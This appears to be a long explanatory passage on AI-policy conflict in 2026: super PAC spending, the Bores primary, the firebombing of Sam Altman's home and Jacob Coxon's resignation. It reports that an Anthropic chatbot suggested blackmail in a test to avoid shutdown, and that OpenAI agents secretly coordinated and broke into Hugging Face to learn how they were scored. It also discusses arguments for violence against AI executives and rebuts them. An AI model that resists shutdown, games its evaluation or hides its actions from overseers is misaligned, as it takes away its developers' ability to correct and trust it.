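A company can also exaggerate one danger and neglect another. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says that Anthropic has always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from existing systems. Criminals have used Claude to commit fraud and steal Mexican government data, according to the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*.

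Anthropic has long argued that leading on safety requires building the most advanced models, as Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported in 2023. Someone who believes this, and expects less careful people to build superintelligence anyway, would both warn about AI and build it, without exaggerating the danger or being indifferent to it. Liron Shapira, quoted by Albergotti, accepts that Anthropic's employees are sincerely worried but thinks their work makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build AI. The company's defence holds only if Anthropic is more careful than its competitors and doesn't make them go faster. Anthropic made the first condition harder to believe by dropping its promise to pause alone, and METR's finding about the company's speed casts doubt on the second.

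## Campaign money and paid messages in the 2026 elections

The dispute over who profits from AI rules also reached voters in the congressional elections of November 2026. Investors and executives who want light regulation funded one network of super PACs, and people who want stricter rules, many of them at Anthropic, funded another. Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited money but may not coordinate with candidates.

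### Leading the Future

Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, founded Leading the Future, according to Texas Public Radio. When it launched in August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that it would support AI-friendly politicians in both parties and follow Sacks's position on regulation. Its main aim is a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. It copied its method from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that rewarded friendly candidates and attacked hostile ones. Leading the Future passes the money it raises to Think Big, which spends on Democrats, and American Mission, which spends on Republicans. A nonprofit arm, Build American AI, runs issue campaigns and doesn't have to name its donors.

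The group's announcements and its filings give different fundraising totals. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) repeats the network's claim that it raised $125 million in 2025. But Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the Federal Election Commission, shows $50.3 million. Andreessen, Horowitz, Brockman and Brockman's wife, Anna, gave nearly all of that, at $12.5 million each. Citation Needed later counted $80.8 million across the network's committees for the whole campaign. The larger figures probably include pledges and may include gifts to the nonprofit. A pledge can be useful even if the money never arrives, because a politician who fears an attack will respond to the announcement.

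### Public First

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead Public First, the network that opposes Leading the Future. Public First has a similar structure, with a nonprofit, Public First Action, and two super PACs, the Democratic Jobs and Democracy PAC and the Republican Defending Our Values. It wants AI companies to disclose more and governments to supervise them more closely. In June 2026 its organisers said they had raised over $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

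Anthropic gave the nonprofit Public First Action $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. In its July announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the group could not use either gift to influence the election of any candidate. This restriction limits election spending less than it seems to, because a nonprofit with $40 million for policy work can spend more of its other money on elections. Amodei and several of his employees also gave directly to the super PACs, and Citation Needed's *Public First* lists $1 million from Amodei. On the other side, Brockman donates personally, and OpenAI says it is staying out of the elections. Headlines about a war between OpenAI and Anthropic were therefore imprecise but had some basis.

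Public First was less open about its donors than its opponent, Leading the Future. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* found it ironic that a group campaigning for transparency passed money from unnamed donors to its super PACs. By the end of September, the nonprofit had sent more than $23 million to its two party arms, according to filings collected in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). If none of this money was Anthropic's, it came from donors voters can't identify. Leading the Future names the donors to its super PACs, but in *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026), the watchdog group Campaign Legal Center accused two of those super PACs, Think Big and American Mission, of paying suppliers through shell companies to hide their spending.

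### The advertisements about Alex Bores

Leading the Future's first major target was Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman running in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires large AI companies to report on their safeguards against catastrophes such as engineered viruses. Newsday (2026) reported that the super PAC opposed his original bill but accepted the modified version that became law.

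Think Big's January advertisement was about deportations. Bores used to work for Palantir, a data company whose customers include Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. The narrator said that "ICE is powered by Bores' tech", according to Wright's *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations*. The advertisement also claimed that Bores had made hundreds of thousands of dollars from "building and selling the tech for ICE".

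Bores worked at Palantir while it had a contract with ICE. He says he never worked on that contract and that he left because of it, although the controversy had begun well before he quit. His campaign sent Think Big a letter demanding that it withdraw the claims, according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026). Josh Vlasto, a strategist for both super PACs, responded by calling on Bores to disclose which products he had worked on and whether ICE had used them. Those were reasonable questions, but the advertisement had already given voters an answer.

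Bores's time at Palantir is relevant to whether voters should trust him, but not to whether the RAISE Act is a good law, and that law was the reason Leading the Future opposed him. The attack also looked opportunistic because Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, had given money to the network's Republican arm, though Vlasto pointed out that this arm was not paying for the advertisement.

The network did talk to journalists about AI. Vlasto told City & State that Bores wanted "to appease his ideologically motivated doomer supporters", and his colleague Jesse Hunt asked CNN, "How doomer do we get here". The network's messages to voters were about ICE instead, probably because ICE was so unpopular in the heavily Democratic district. AI regulation would have been a poor subject for an attack there. In a Gallup survey that Wright cites, 80% of Americans wanted to keep rules for AI safety even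 if that slowed AI development.

By June, groups with ties to Anthropic had spent millions of dollars on Bores, and a Think Big advertisement called him "bought and sold" by corporate interests. It was one of three advertisements about him in a commercial break during a candidates' debate (Fortune, 2026). If the accusation means that Anthropic's money produced his views, it has the order of events wrong, because he sponsored the RAISE Act before Public First spent anything on his campaign. Donors could still hope to influence him later.

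As Fortune described them, the other two advertisements, which supported Bores, didn't explain the case for regulating AI either. One presented him as a champion of the working class. In the other, a robotic voice introduced itself as "the AI super PAC funded by Trump's megadonors designed to destroy Alex Bores". The description of the donors was fair, since Andreessen and Brockman had given heavily to Trump's side. But the advertisement, like Think Big's about ICE, encouraged Democrats to judge a dispute over AI by its connection to Trump.

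### How Bores used the attacks, and how he lost

Bores made his opponents the subject of his campaign. He called them "AI Goliaths" and "AI oligarchs" and thanked the super PAC for its "partnership" in drawing attention to AI. His staff had not planned to build the campaign around AI safety, according to The Verge (2026). Nguyen (2026) argued that the attacks turned a little-known assemblyman into "the poster child for AI safety regulation".

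They also brought him money. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, pledged about $3.5 million and said he was responding to OpenAI's "threats to make examples of candidates". But the money gave Bores's rivals another argument against him. One of them, Jack Schlossberg, told him he was in the middle of "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Bores replied that the contest was between two ideologies, and that teachers and progressive activists also supported him.

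Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, won the primary on 23 June with 39.1% of the vote to Bores's 35.0%, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. Groups supporting Bores spent $19.26 million, of which about $15 million came from Public First's Democratic arm. Leading the Future spent $8.15 million against him. The primary was the second most expensive House primary on record, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler*.

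Bores, the main target of Leading the Future, lost even though his supporters spent more than twice as much as the group did. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reported that people had expected Lasher to win, and that he had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York. The retiring congressman had also chosen Lasher as his successor. Lasher won by four points, a margin small enough that the advertisements could have made the difference, though Bores might have done worse without the attention they brought him.

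The result made little difference to the policies the district's voters could expect. Lasher had supported the RAISE Act, and Carson had said of his side before the vote, "We win either way." In his victory speech, Lasher told both groups of AI donors, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. On this view, Leading the Future wanted to show legislators elsewhere what could happen if they wrote a law like Bores's, while Public First wanted to show them that they would have help. The signal may have led some legislators not to write bills, an effect that is hard to measure and that election results don't show. The attack also hurt Leading the Future's fundraising. Brockman backed out of a planned second gift of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected,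 according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

### The November results

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
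| Candidates elected | 41, with two races still undecided | 10 |

These figures, from NDTV Profit, are weak evidence that Leading the Future's advertisements worked, though they appear to favour the group. Both networks had done most of their spending in the primaries. According to HR NEWS, The Intercept found that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats. If 48 candidates each had a 90% chance of winning without any help, about 43 of them would be expected to win.

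The group did worse where the outcome was in doubt. Its network spent between $4 million and $5 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points. She lost. So did Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, who had each received more than $500,000 in support, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. The advertisements may still have helped, because Democrats made gains across the country and Graham might have lost by more without the advertising. The same swing hurt Public First, since several of its losing candidates were Republicans.

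In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future spent about $300,000 to support the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, and Public First spent more than $850,000 to support the Republican Scott Singer. Moskowitz won, but he already held the seat and it was a good year for Democrats, so the result does not show how much the advertisements contributed. Measuring that would require showing them to some randomly chosen voters and not to others.

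Winning candidates also don't always act as donors hoped. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then supported the kind of state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Public First had a stronger case that it helped elect people who share its aims. The winners it backed included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, who was behind Colorado's AI law. Both already held those views before Public First spent money on their races.

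Public opinion was moving against the industry in any case. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. In another exit poll, cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Earlier in the year, Blue Rose Research had found that AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance. The questions were different, and the inclusion of data centres in the exit poll may explain much of the gap. Many winning candidates had campaigned against data centres, and electricity bills were a common complaint.

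Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, quote Bores as saying that an alliance with "the worst parts of the AI industry is just kryptonite for a campaign". That fits Graham's defeat but is hard to reconcile with the 41 candidates who won with the industry's support. On election night, Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator who won easily in Georgia, said that tech titans "build bunkers while warning" that AI could kill everyone. He used the warning to attack the people who build AI, and his remark doesn't show whether he believes it.

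### Paying creators to talk about AI

Risk advocates also paid for messages outside the election campaigns. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, sponsored videos by popular YouTube creators. The videos on its own channel had drawn just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, according to *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, an April 2026 Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views, and an episode of SciShow, a science programme from the author Hank Green, drew 1.8 million.

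The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects about AI and planned to spend $100,000 a month. A separate eight-week fellowship in Berkeley required participating creators to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society, which could include job losses as well as extinction.

View counts measure how often people started a video, so they don't show whether anyone changed their mind. Green himself said he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", but that he took all the views seriously and wanted his audience to hear them.

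ControlAI talks openly to journalists about its sponsorships, but it isn't clear how prominently each video disclosed the payment. Viewers need that information more than newspaper readers do, because they may trust a science presenter to choose topics on their merits. They should know when a campaign group has paid for a topic and whether the group had any say over the script.

Disclosure doesn't prevent exaggeration. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", after which it drew 10 million views. He had found a basis for the word in Anthropic's paper, but he promoted a detail over the main finding because it attracted more viewers.

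No comparable figures seem to have been published for creators whom the AI industry pays. The industry does fund persuasion through Build American AI, which, according to Citation Needed, organises "grassroots" campaigns and presents them as broad public support. Leading the Future's filing shows that it gave the group $500,000 in 2025, but the group's other donors are unknown. A creator who took money from Build American AI should give viewers the same information as one who took money from ControlAI.

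Sacks blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that people ranked existential risk lowest among their concerns about AI, below lost jobs and damage to relationships. If that is right, the paid warnings about extinction are probably not the main cause of the hostility. The finding is awkward for the foundation's cause, but it also supports the case for more marketing of AI safety, which is the foundation's own work.

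## The April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home and the charge of incitement

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The attack injured nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas who had warned online that AI could end humanity. Within two days a White House adviser was blaming "doomers" for the attack. Accelerationists had until then mostly accused risk advocates of misleading voters and damaging the AI industry, but some now accused them of helping to cause an attempted murder.

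### The criminal case

Federal prosecutors allege that Moreno-Gama travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), he went from Altman's house to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break in, and threatened to burn down the building and kill anyone inside. Officers found him with a document that called for killing AI executives and investors. Prosecutors say that in it he admitted trying to kill Altman.

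The federal charges concern explosives and an unregistered firearm. The state charges are heavier and include two counts of attempted murder, one concerning Altman and the other a security guard at his home. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) also lists attempted arson and several other felonies. Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May, according to Newsday (2026).

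His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the attack a "property crime, at best". She accused prosecutors of exploiting a young man's mental illness to win a billionaire's support, according to WOKV's *Attorney for suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home* (2026). Brooke Jenkins, the district attorney, replied that the attack was targeted and that she would have treated any victim's case the same way. Ward later said her client had been suffering from acute psychosis, as ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported in July. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to determine whether there is enough evidence for a trial. News outlets don't seem to have reported its outcome.

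It isn't certain that the attacker acted alone. In June police were trying to identify a woman who had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel on his behalf, and they considered her a possible co-conspirator (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*), though the call is thin evidence of a conspiracy. *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that there was also gunfire at Altman's home two days after the firebombing, but that the authorities attributed only the first attack to hatred of AI.

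### What the suspect believed and whom he contacted

The document police found refers to humanity's "impending extinction". Moreno-Gama had called AI development "a race to the grave" in online messages, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’*. He also discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" with the hosts of a podcast about AI, KRDO reported. The phrase refers to the man accused of killing the head of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare. That killing had nothing to do with AI, so Moreno-Gama's ideas about violence did not come only from warnings of extinction.

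He had been in contact with two campaign groups. PauseAI wants a halt to the development of the most advanced AI and rejects lawbreaking. It said in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that he had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. Moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. He held no role in the group and attended none of its events. One message, quoted by Goldman (2026) in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." A campaigner could mean joining a protest by that, and it looks sinister mainly because of the attack that followed.

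Stop AI broke away from PauseAI and favours civil disobedience. It said that Moreno-Gama joined its online forum, introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting after getting a firm "yes".

Both accounts come from groups with a reason to play down the connection. PauseAI did volunteer the embarrassing detail that a moderator began deleting his messages after the attack and stopped when colleagues realised investigators might need them. Nothing published so far suggests that either group helped or encouraged him.

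Stop AI was more closely connected to an earlier threat. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. Kirchner had disappeared after allegedly assaulting Matthew Hall, another of the group's leaders, during a dispute in which Kirchner reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Stop AI says it removed him that year. He was still missing in April 2026.

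### How a warning could justify violence

Sriram Krishnan, a technology investor and White House adviser on AI, wrote, "The doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite." The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) quotes him and also reports that Jenkins asked the country to reflect on "incendiary rhetoric" about AI.

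Inciting normally means urging, and Krishnan gave no example of a risk advocate urging anyone to attack Altman. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who co-wrote the Abundance Institute's paper on the AI "technopanic", made a more careful accusation. She told Goldman that Holly Elmore, the director of PauseAI US, is "never advocating violence", but argued that when people like Yudkowsky keep insisting that extinction is imminent, "it should not be surprising when someone is driven to extreme action".

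Her accusation seems to rest on a principle most people accept, that it is permissible to use force against someone who is about to kill others, and more force when more lives are at stake. If an AI company is about to kill everyone, almost any act against the people who run it seems proportionate. Listeners already hold the moral principle, so the speaker only has to supply the claim about extinction. Certainty makes the conclusion easier to reach, because someone who is sure of dying soon has less reason to wait for Congress than someone who puts the risk at 10% and can still hope that laws or luck will prevent the disaster.

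The usual conditions for defensive force include that it be proportionate, that it have a real prospect of preventing the harm, and that there be no peaceful alternative. Risk advocates mostly answered the charge by denying that violence had a real prospect of preventing the harm.

### Whether violence would help

Critics had already accused Yudkowsky of promoting violence because of the air-strike passage in his TIME essay. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he argues that a ban would have to work everywhere, because a superintelligence built in Iceland could kill people in Texas. If one executive left, the company would replace him, and if one company closed, its rivals would buy the chips. He thinks stopping 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of humanity.

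Yudkowsky compares violence to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which doesn't work however desperate the parent is. A reader objected that an attacker would probably reason differently. Puppies have no connection with cancer, but Altman has some influence on AI, so an attacker might believe that removing him would at least gain time. Yudkowsky's point about replacement is a better reply to that belief than the puppy comparison.

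He also argues that violence harms the movement. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* predicts that news coverage would shift from the risks of AI to crime, and that company staff would start to treat safety advocates as enemies. Something like that shift in coverage happened in April, when Elmore flew to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, and landed to find journalists asking her about the firebombing.

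The research on protest supports part of this. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post who had reviewed the literature was 80% confident that violent protests don't work but only 40% confident that they backfire. Another replied that many of the studies measure how people react to groups described as violent, and that successful violent movements may not be described that way. The studies also concern protests, and firebombing someone's home might provoke a much stronger reaction.

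The stakes alone can't justify a crime on the grounds that it has a tiny chance of saving humanity. The crime might also make extinction slightly more likely, for example by discrediting the people who are trying to pass a law, and the number of lives at stake is no guide to which effect is larger.

An argument that violence would fail may also leave readers wondering whether its author would still oppose violence that could succeed. Mowshowitz wrote in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that violence "would be immoral even if it were effective". Yudkowsky says he relied on the practical argument because some readers wouldn't believe moral assurances from his side.

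### Who is responsible for a listener's conclusions

Yudkowsky accuses some critics of concluding that extinction is impossible because belief in it might lead to violence. That would be a fallacy, since a believer's violence is no evidence about whether anyone can control a superintelligence. He points out that people in 1945 feared a global nuclear war without attacking the owners of uranium mines, and that some of them later built a system for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

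Weiss-Blatt's charge doesn't depend on the fallacy, because a warning can be true and still make a few listeners dangerous. In reply, Yudkowsky accepts that leaders should tell their followers to be peaceful, and says that they do. But he thinks they can't be expected to succeed with every mentally ill person. If they were, he argues, one such person could stop a whole society from discussing a danger.

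That standard is reasonable, and accelerationists need it too. A disturbed reader of Andreessen's manifesto, with its talk of murder, could infer that attacking a regulator would defend the innocent, and few people would blame Andreessen for the attack if he had never suggested violence. But speakers on either side are still responsible for claiming more certainty than their evidence supports, because exaggerated warnings make desperate conclusions more tempting and add no information about the danger.

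Several people answered Krishnan by pointing out that AI executives make similar predictions. Altman once wrote of "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" (quoted in Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*), and Musk has called AI a "fundamental existential risk for human civilization". This reply shows that Krishnan assigned blame selectively, but not that the warnings are harmless. If Weiss-Blatt is right, the executives share the responsibility. They may deserve more of it, because listeners have less reason to dismiss a warning from the people creating the danger. But most of the executives describe extinction as a possibility, and her argument applies most strongly to people who present it as a certainty.

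The defence's account makes it harder to assign blame. Psychosis and frightening rhetoric could both have contributed to the attack, with the illness weakening Moreno-Gama's restraint and the rhetoric suggesting a target. Nobody can observe what he would have done if he had never read about AI risk.

### Apocalyptic belief and violence

In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, Abrams (2026) argues that people who expect the end of the world tolerate more risk and are more willing to take extreme action. She cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they believed "we are living in the end times". The poll did not measure violence or support for it. Almost all of these believers must be peaceful because there are so many of them, so the belief alone is a very poor predictor of who will attack someone.

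Abrams also cites the Islamic State, which used an apocalyptic vision to justify brutality, and Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who carried out bombings for nearly 20 years because he thought modern technology would end in disaster. The closest parallel is the Zizians, a cult-like group that she links to six deaths. Its leader, Ziz LaSota, came from the rationalist community and gradually grew to see AI as a threat to humanity and violence as a way to stop it. Abrams adds that LaSota doesn't represent that community.

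These cases show that apocalyptic belief can accompany violence and help people to justify it. They can't show how often this happens, because Abrams chose them for being violent. Estimating that would require comparing them with people who held the same beliefs and hurt nobody. The Islamic State is also a weak comparison because its leaders presented killing as a duty, whereas the leading risk advocates tell followers not to kill. Abrams goes beyond her evidence when she writes that Moreno-Gama's mindset "led him to attack" Altman, since no court had established that he was the attacker or what the motive was.

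Robert Pape, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, told the Washington Post that he has tracked Americans' growing tolerance for violence in support of their beliefs. He was speaking about political violence in general, but his finding suggests that an attack over AI could be part of a wider change. Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who studies anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that groups seeking regulation or a pause clearly differ from those that want to destroy technology by force. He thinks that ignoring people's concerns can lead to extremism, and gives the example of the Luddites, English textile workers who turned to violence after nobody listened to them.

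PauseAI makes the related claim in its own defence that organised campaigns give frightened people something peaceful to do. This is plausible, but Moreno-Gama had access to such a campaign for two years. The groups may restrain many others who never make the news, but that is as hard to measure as the harm Weiss-Blatt attributes to the groups.

### Threats against other people

Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) found "no clear trend" of AI-related violence as of April. The Bridging Divides Initiative, a Princeton group that tracks political violence, had counted, over a year, at least six cases of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centres. Days before the attack on Altman, someone fired shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor who had backed a data centre. Gibson found a note reading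 "No data centers". Police had given no motive, but local opponents of data centres usually complain about electricity bills and noise, so hostility to AI can become threatening without any belief that AI will cause human extinction.

The Princeton count covers officials, so it doesn't measure how often people threaten AI researchers or campaigners. Kirchner, who allegedly assaulted the campaigner Hall, came from Hall's own movement.

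Yudkowsky also accuses some accelerationists of taunting risk advocates on social media, before and after the attack, for not being violent. He reproduces posts as evidence and notes that other accelerationists objected to them. The taunts are irresponsible by the standard Weiss-Blatt applies to warnings, and arguably worse than the warnings, because they raise the subject of violence directly. Yudkowsky's guess that the writers would find an attack acceptable because it would help their side has less support, since they could merely want to make an opponent look inconsistent.

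### Whether anyone changed their language

Risk advocates condemned the attack quickly. The Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest single funder, called it "utterly indefensible" the same day in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026). MIRI doesn't seem to have issued a statement separate from Yudkowsky's essay.

Fewer risk advocates reconsidered how they talk. Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, thought it wrong to blame the AI safety community but said that preventing radicalisation had to be "an active, ongoing effort". Mowshowitz criticised some of his own side, and the audio version of his post on the DWAtV Podcast has a chapter called "Some Who Are Worried About AI Need To Address Their Rhetoric". PauseAI called for "solutions not despair" in *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI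 pause*, but presented this as its existing approach. Yudkowsky kept predicting extinction as firmly as before. Nobody seems to have systematically compared either camp's language before and after April.

Altman asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", but he also wrote, in a blog post quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Opposition Toward OpenAI Brings Two Violent Attacks on CEO’s Home*, that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified". He urged people to work through the democratic process. Platformer, whose author's fiancé works at Anthropic, agreed that people who can restrain AI companies through votes and laws are much less likely to turn to violence, but objected that OpenAI had lobbied against such laws, including SB 1047.

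## Jacob Coxon's resignation and the backlash of September 2026

Journalists had asked risk advocates about violence after the firebombing in April, but by September they were asking AI companies whether they could control their systems. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, and Jacob Coxon, a little-known researcher, had left Anthropic with a warning about extinction. Accelerationists replied that Coxon was the face of an organised campaign, and a prominent critic of the AI companies soon made a similar accusation about their reply.

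### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, could hack into computers. It meant to keep them off the internet, but they broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI's own systems without alerting anyone, as Texas Public Radio reported. METR's investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test. OpenAI took about a week to work out that its own agents were probably responsible.

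Earlier examples of AI systems defying their developers, such as the blackmail test, came mostly from staged experiments, which sceptics could dismiss as artificial, but this incident had a real victim. It is good evidence that a developer can lose control of its agents without noticing. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, because the agents had a narrow aim and the attack ended after three days.

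Mowshowitz writes that the break-in sped up a change in opinion that reached its tipping point with Coxon's resignation. He lists a lawsuit against OpenAI, a subpoena from California's Attorney General and a Senate subcommittee hearing on "rogue AI". A sympathetic spectator he quotes said that no senator at the hearing treated the break-in as an ordinary industrial accident, and that one asked whether to make recursive self-improvement illegal. But the hearing came after the resignation, so it doesn't show what effect the break-in would have had by itself.

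### What Coxon wrote

Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He spent most of that time at OpenAI and the last four months at Anthropic. On 8 September he announced his resignation in seven posts on X. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes his accusation that neither company was "acting responsibly".

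In his most repeated claim, Coxon wrote that his colleagues at the AI companies "earnestly believe" the technology could kill everyone before the decade is over. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* also quotes him as saying that executives tone this down for the press and admit their fear in private.

Coxon then explained why they carry on, in posts translated in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. He said that many people at OpenAI had not taken the danger to heart. People at Anthropic understood it, he said, but they expected nobody else to act responsibly and concluded that they had to get there first. Coxon thought that no private company should take such a gamble, and that his colleagues were too sure there was no better course. He thought the Hugging Face attack had made it easier for American companies to agree on a slower pace.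 He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, which he thought might take something as costly as a temporary ban on improving models.

The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that the posts had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as the safety researcher Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI received. One person can account for several views, so the number of readers was much smaller.

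### How far his colleagues agreed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was "correct here". He put the chance that AI kills all humans "within the next decade" at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

Coxon's claim about what insiders believe was hard for outsiders to check, so Hubinger's confirmation matters, but it is less complete than some accounts suggest. Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, 2030, whereas Hubinger's estimate runs to 2036. paddo changed Hubinger's period to "this decade", which makes the forecasts look closer than they are. Hubinger also accepted Coxon's description of the danger but stayed in his job, not accepting that leaving was the right response.

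Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. On 12 September he published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries coordinate their pace, and that governments seek international agreement. He also wanted regulation to bind companies that refused to take part. Altman and Musk endorsed the idea of pacing development. These responses partly answered Coxon, who had argued that coordination was possible, but Amodei intended to keep building AI in the meantime.

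### Criticism of the claims

Sacks asked on the All-In podcast what Coxon had actually revealed. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, an article by the political commentator Alexander Muse that sets out Sacks's case at length, points out that Coxon produced no document and revealed no hidden incident. When WIRED asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners, Coxon answered, "No, not yet." According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, he told Axios the same thing and said he feared competition would push companies to skip safety checks.

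This is a fair criticism of journalists who called Coxon a whistleblower, a label he rejects. When he wrote that the companies were not acting responsibly, he meant that racing towards superintelligence is itself irresponsible, not that he had seen anyone break a rule. Neither his resignation nor Hubinger's reply adds technical evidence for that argument.

Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that Jensen Huang praised Coxon's courage but questioned his claims about the future and called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Huang's chip sales give him a reason to oppose a slowdown, but he at least disputed the forecast.

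Other critics focused on Amodei's remedy. Muse argues that any rule requiring a developer to monitor or withdraw its models would exclude open models, because nobody can recall a downloaded copy. That is true of such rules even if the people proposing them don't want to ban open models. The investor David Friedberg objected that in any pause "someone is controlling the gas pedal", and Muse asks who would decide when development could resume. Supporters of a pause need to answer that question. Someone could accept both objections and still agree with Coxon about the danger.

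### Attacks on his politics and associates

Much of the counter-attack focused on Coxon's associations. He had belonged to London's rationalist community and held a fellowship at Newspeak House, where people interested in technology and politics live and meet. In 2022 he received a scholarship of roughly $20,000 from a programme of Good Ventures, a foundation close to effective altruism. Sacks suggested that Coxon might have joined Anthropic already planning to leave.

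Muse supports Sacks on most points but does not rely on this suggestion, because the fellowship and the scholarship "fit either story". They also came before Coxon's years at OpenAI, when he didn't behave like a campaigner. A former colleague there described him to the Hindustan Times as a "normal researcher", and a friend recalled failing to persuade him that pretraining was dangerous work. His decision to leave Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested doesn't settle the question, since a planner who wanted to look sincere might give up the money just as a sincere person might.

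Critics also labelled risk advocates "woke" and tied them to effective altruism. The White House shared the Defense Department's post rejecting the movement, around the time Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. (Coxon felt obliged to explain that he relates to rationalists but opposes polyamory and veganism, which some of them practise.)

Amodei's essay also made METR a target, because METR is the kind of evaluator he wanted inside AI companies. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares AI safety experts to a "censorship industry" that it says took control of social media. Its case against METR includes the chief executive's support for open borders and METR's work with RAND, a research organisation that gets more than half its money from the US government.

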